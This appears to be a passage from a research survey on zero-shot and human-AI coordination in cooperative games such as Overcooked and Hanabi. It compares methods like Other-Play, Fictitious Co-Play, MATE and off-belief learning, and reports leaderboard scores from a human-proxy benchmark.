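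Eighty people then played with the agents in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The agents from varied kitchens scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play agents did (p < .001), but lower than E3T agents, which had trained in the test kitchen. People still rated the agents from varied kitchens as more enjoyable and less frustrating than the rest, and these agents bumped into people least often. Getting out of the way can lower the score when the person has a poor plan, which may explain why the agents with the best ratings didn't score highest. The two highest-scoring methods both train without a population, which is good evidence for the rival view in these kitchens.

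It probably doesn't extend to games that depend on signals. Hanabi already deals the cards differently in every game, and self-play agents still develop private codes, because a code such as "red means play your newest card" works for any deal. In the standard kitchens, both cooks see everything, so they have little reason to signal.

### A shared object of attention

The repairs so far remove arbitrary choices, but some games require an arbitrary choice. In the game of matching one of five cards, an agent that treats all the cards alike matches its partner only a fifth of the time. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* adds a cue the players can use during the game. In its method, MATE, each agent's network produces a map of where it is attending, and its partner receives that map at the next step. Other-Play relabels the game as before, with each map translated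 into the receiver's labels. An extra training term rewards an agent for attending to the objects its partner is about to attend to.

In the card game, the players have seven steps to settle on a card before they choose privately. MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their own partners and 82% with partners from other runs, while Other-Play and high-entropy agents stayed at chance in cross-play. This comparison favours MATE, because the other agents received no information about their partners and so had nothing to coordinate on. Tests that removed parts of MATE are more informative. Without relabelling, agents matched perfectly in self-play but only at chance in cross-play, so they had turned attention into another private code. Without the term that ties attention to objects, agents matched only at chance, even though they could still see each other's attention maps.

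MATE also helped in a foraging game where two agents must load each apple together. It scored 0.46 in self-play and 0.45 in cross-play, compared with 0.36 and 0.23 for ordinary self-play. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen, its cross-play score was 132, compared with 125 (standard error 14) for high entropy and 117 (standard error 11) for Other-Play, so its lead may be due to chance.

The method requires a detector that picks out the relevant objects during training. Every partner in the tests was another MATE agent, whereas a human partner would have no attention map to send. Eye tracking might provide something similar, but nobody has tested whether MATE agents could use it.

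### Does agreement between seeds carry over to people?

Wolski and colleagues found that agreement between seeds trained with Other-Play carried over to new code in Yokai, but switching to human partners is a much bigger change. In the Hanabi scores above, Other-Play beat level 1 of off-belief learning in cross-play but scored about five points worse with Clone Bot. Choosing between the two methods by cross-play between seeds would therefore have given a human-like player the worse partner.

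*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* provides a common test, using proxies that stand in for human players. The proxies first learned to imitate about 101,000 two-player and 47,000 three-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved through self-play with a penalty for straying from the imitation. The self-play matters because pure imitators often blunder in unfamiliar positions. One two-player imitator scored zero in 11% of games with its own copy and another in 18%, while the finished two-player proxies did so in 0.1% or fewer. Some of the low scores with Clone Bot, which only imitates, may therefore reflect its own mistakes. Researchers who enter the challenge get 1,000 games with the proxies through a website and can't train against them.

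The table gives scores from the first leaderboard, published in June 2025.

| Agent | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Best response to an imitation model | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
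| Ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| Human proxies | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |

Off-belief learning came within two points of the proxies without any human data. Other-Play's median is far above its mean because a typical game went well but many scored very low. Fictitious Co-Play had 144 training partners from 36 seeds but did no better than Other-Play in two-player games, which suggests that a population of self-play agents is a poor substitute for controlling what moves mean. However, the ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play results come from one training run each, and the off-belief agent was an existing one with a different network, so the differences aren't due to the methods alone.

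The high-entropy method is missing from this leaderboard, which came out five months before Forkel and colleagues' paper. The method's cross-play score of 24.45 is the best of any here, but it doesn't measure whether the agents hint as people do. The theorem doesn't settle this either, since it guarantees one policy per game but not that the policy will resemble human play.

The proxies also imitate people imperfectly. They predict a person's exact move 63% of the time with two players and about 44% with three, although several moves are often reasonable. The players they imitate all draw on one website's written conventions, and the researchers have not yet compared the proxies with real people in live games.

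*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two Hanabi agents built with human data in live games. Both agents scored higher with a varied group of strangers than human experts did. But the experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, did better than the agents when their partners were other experts, the people most likely to share their conventions.
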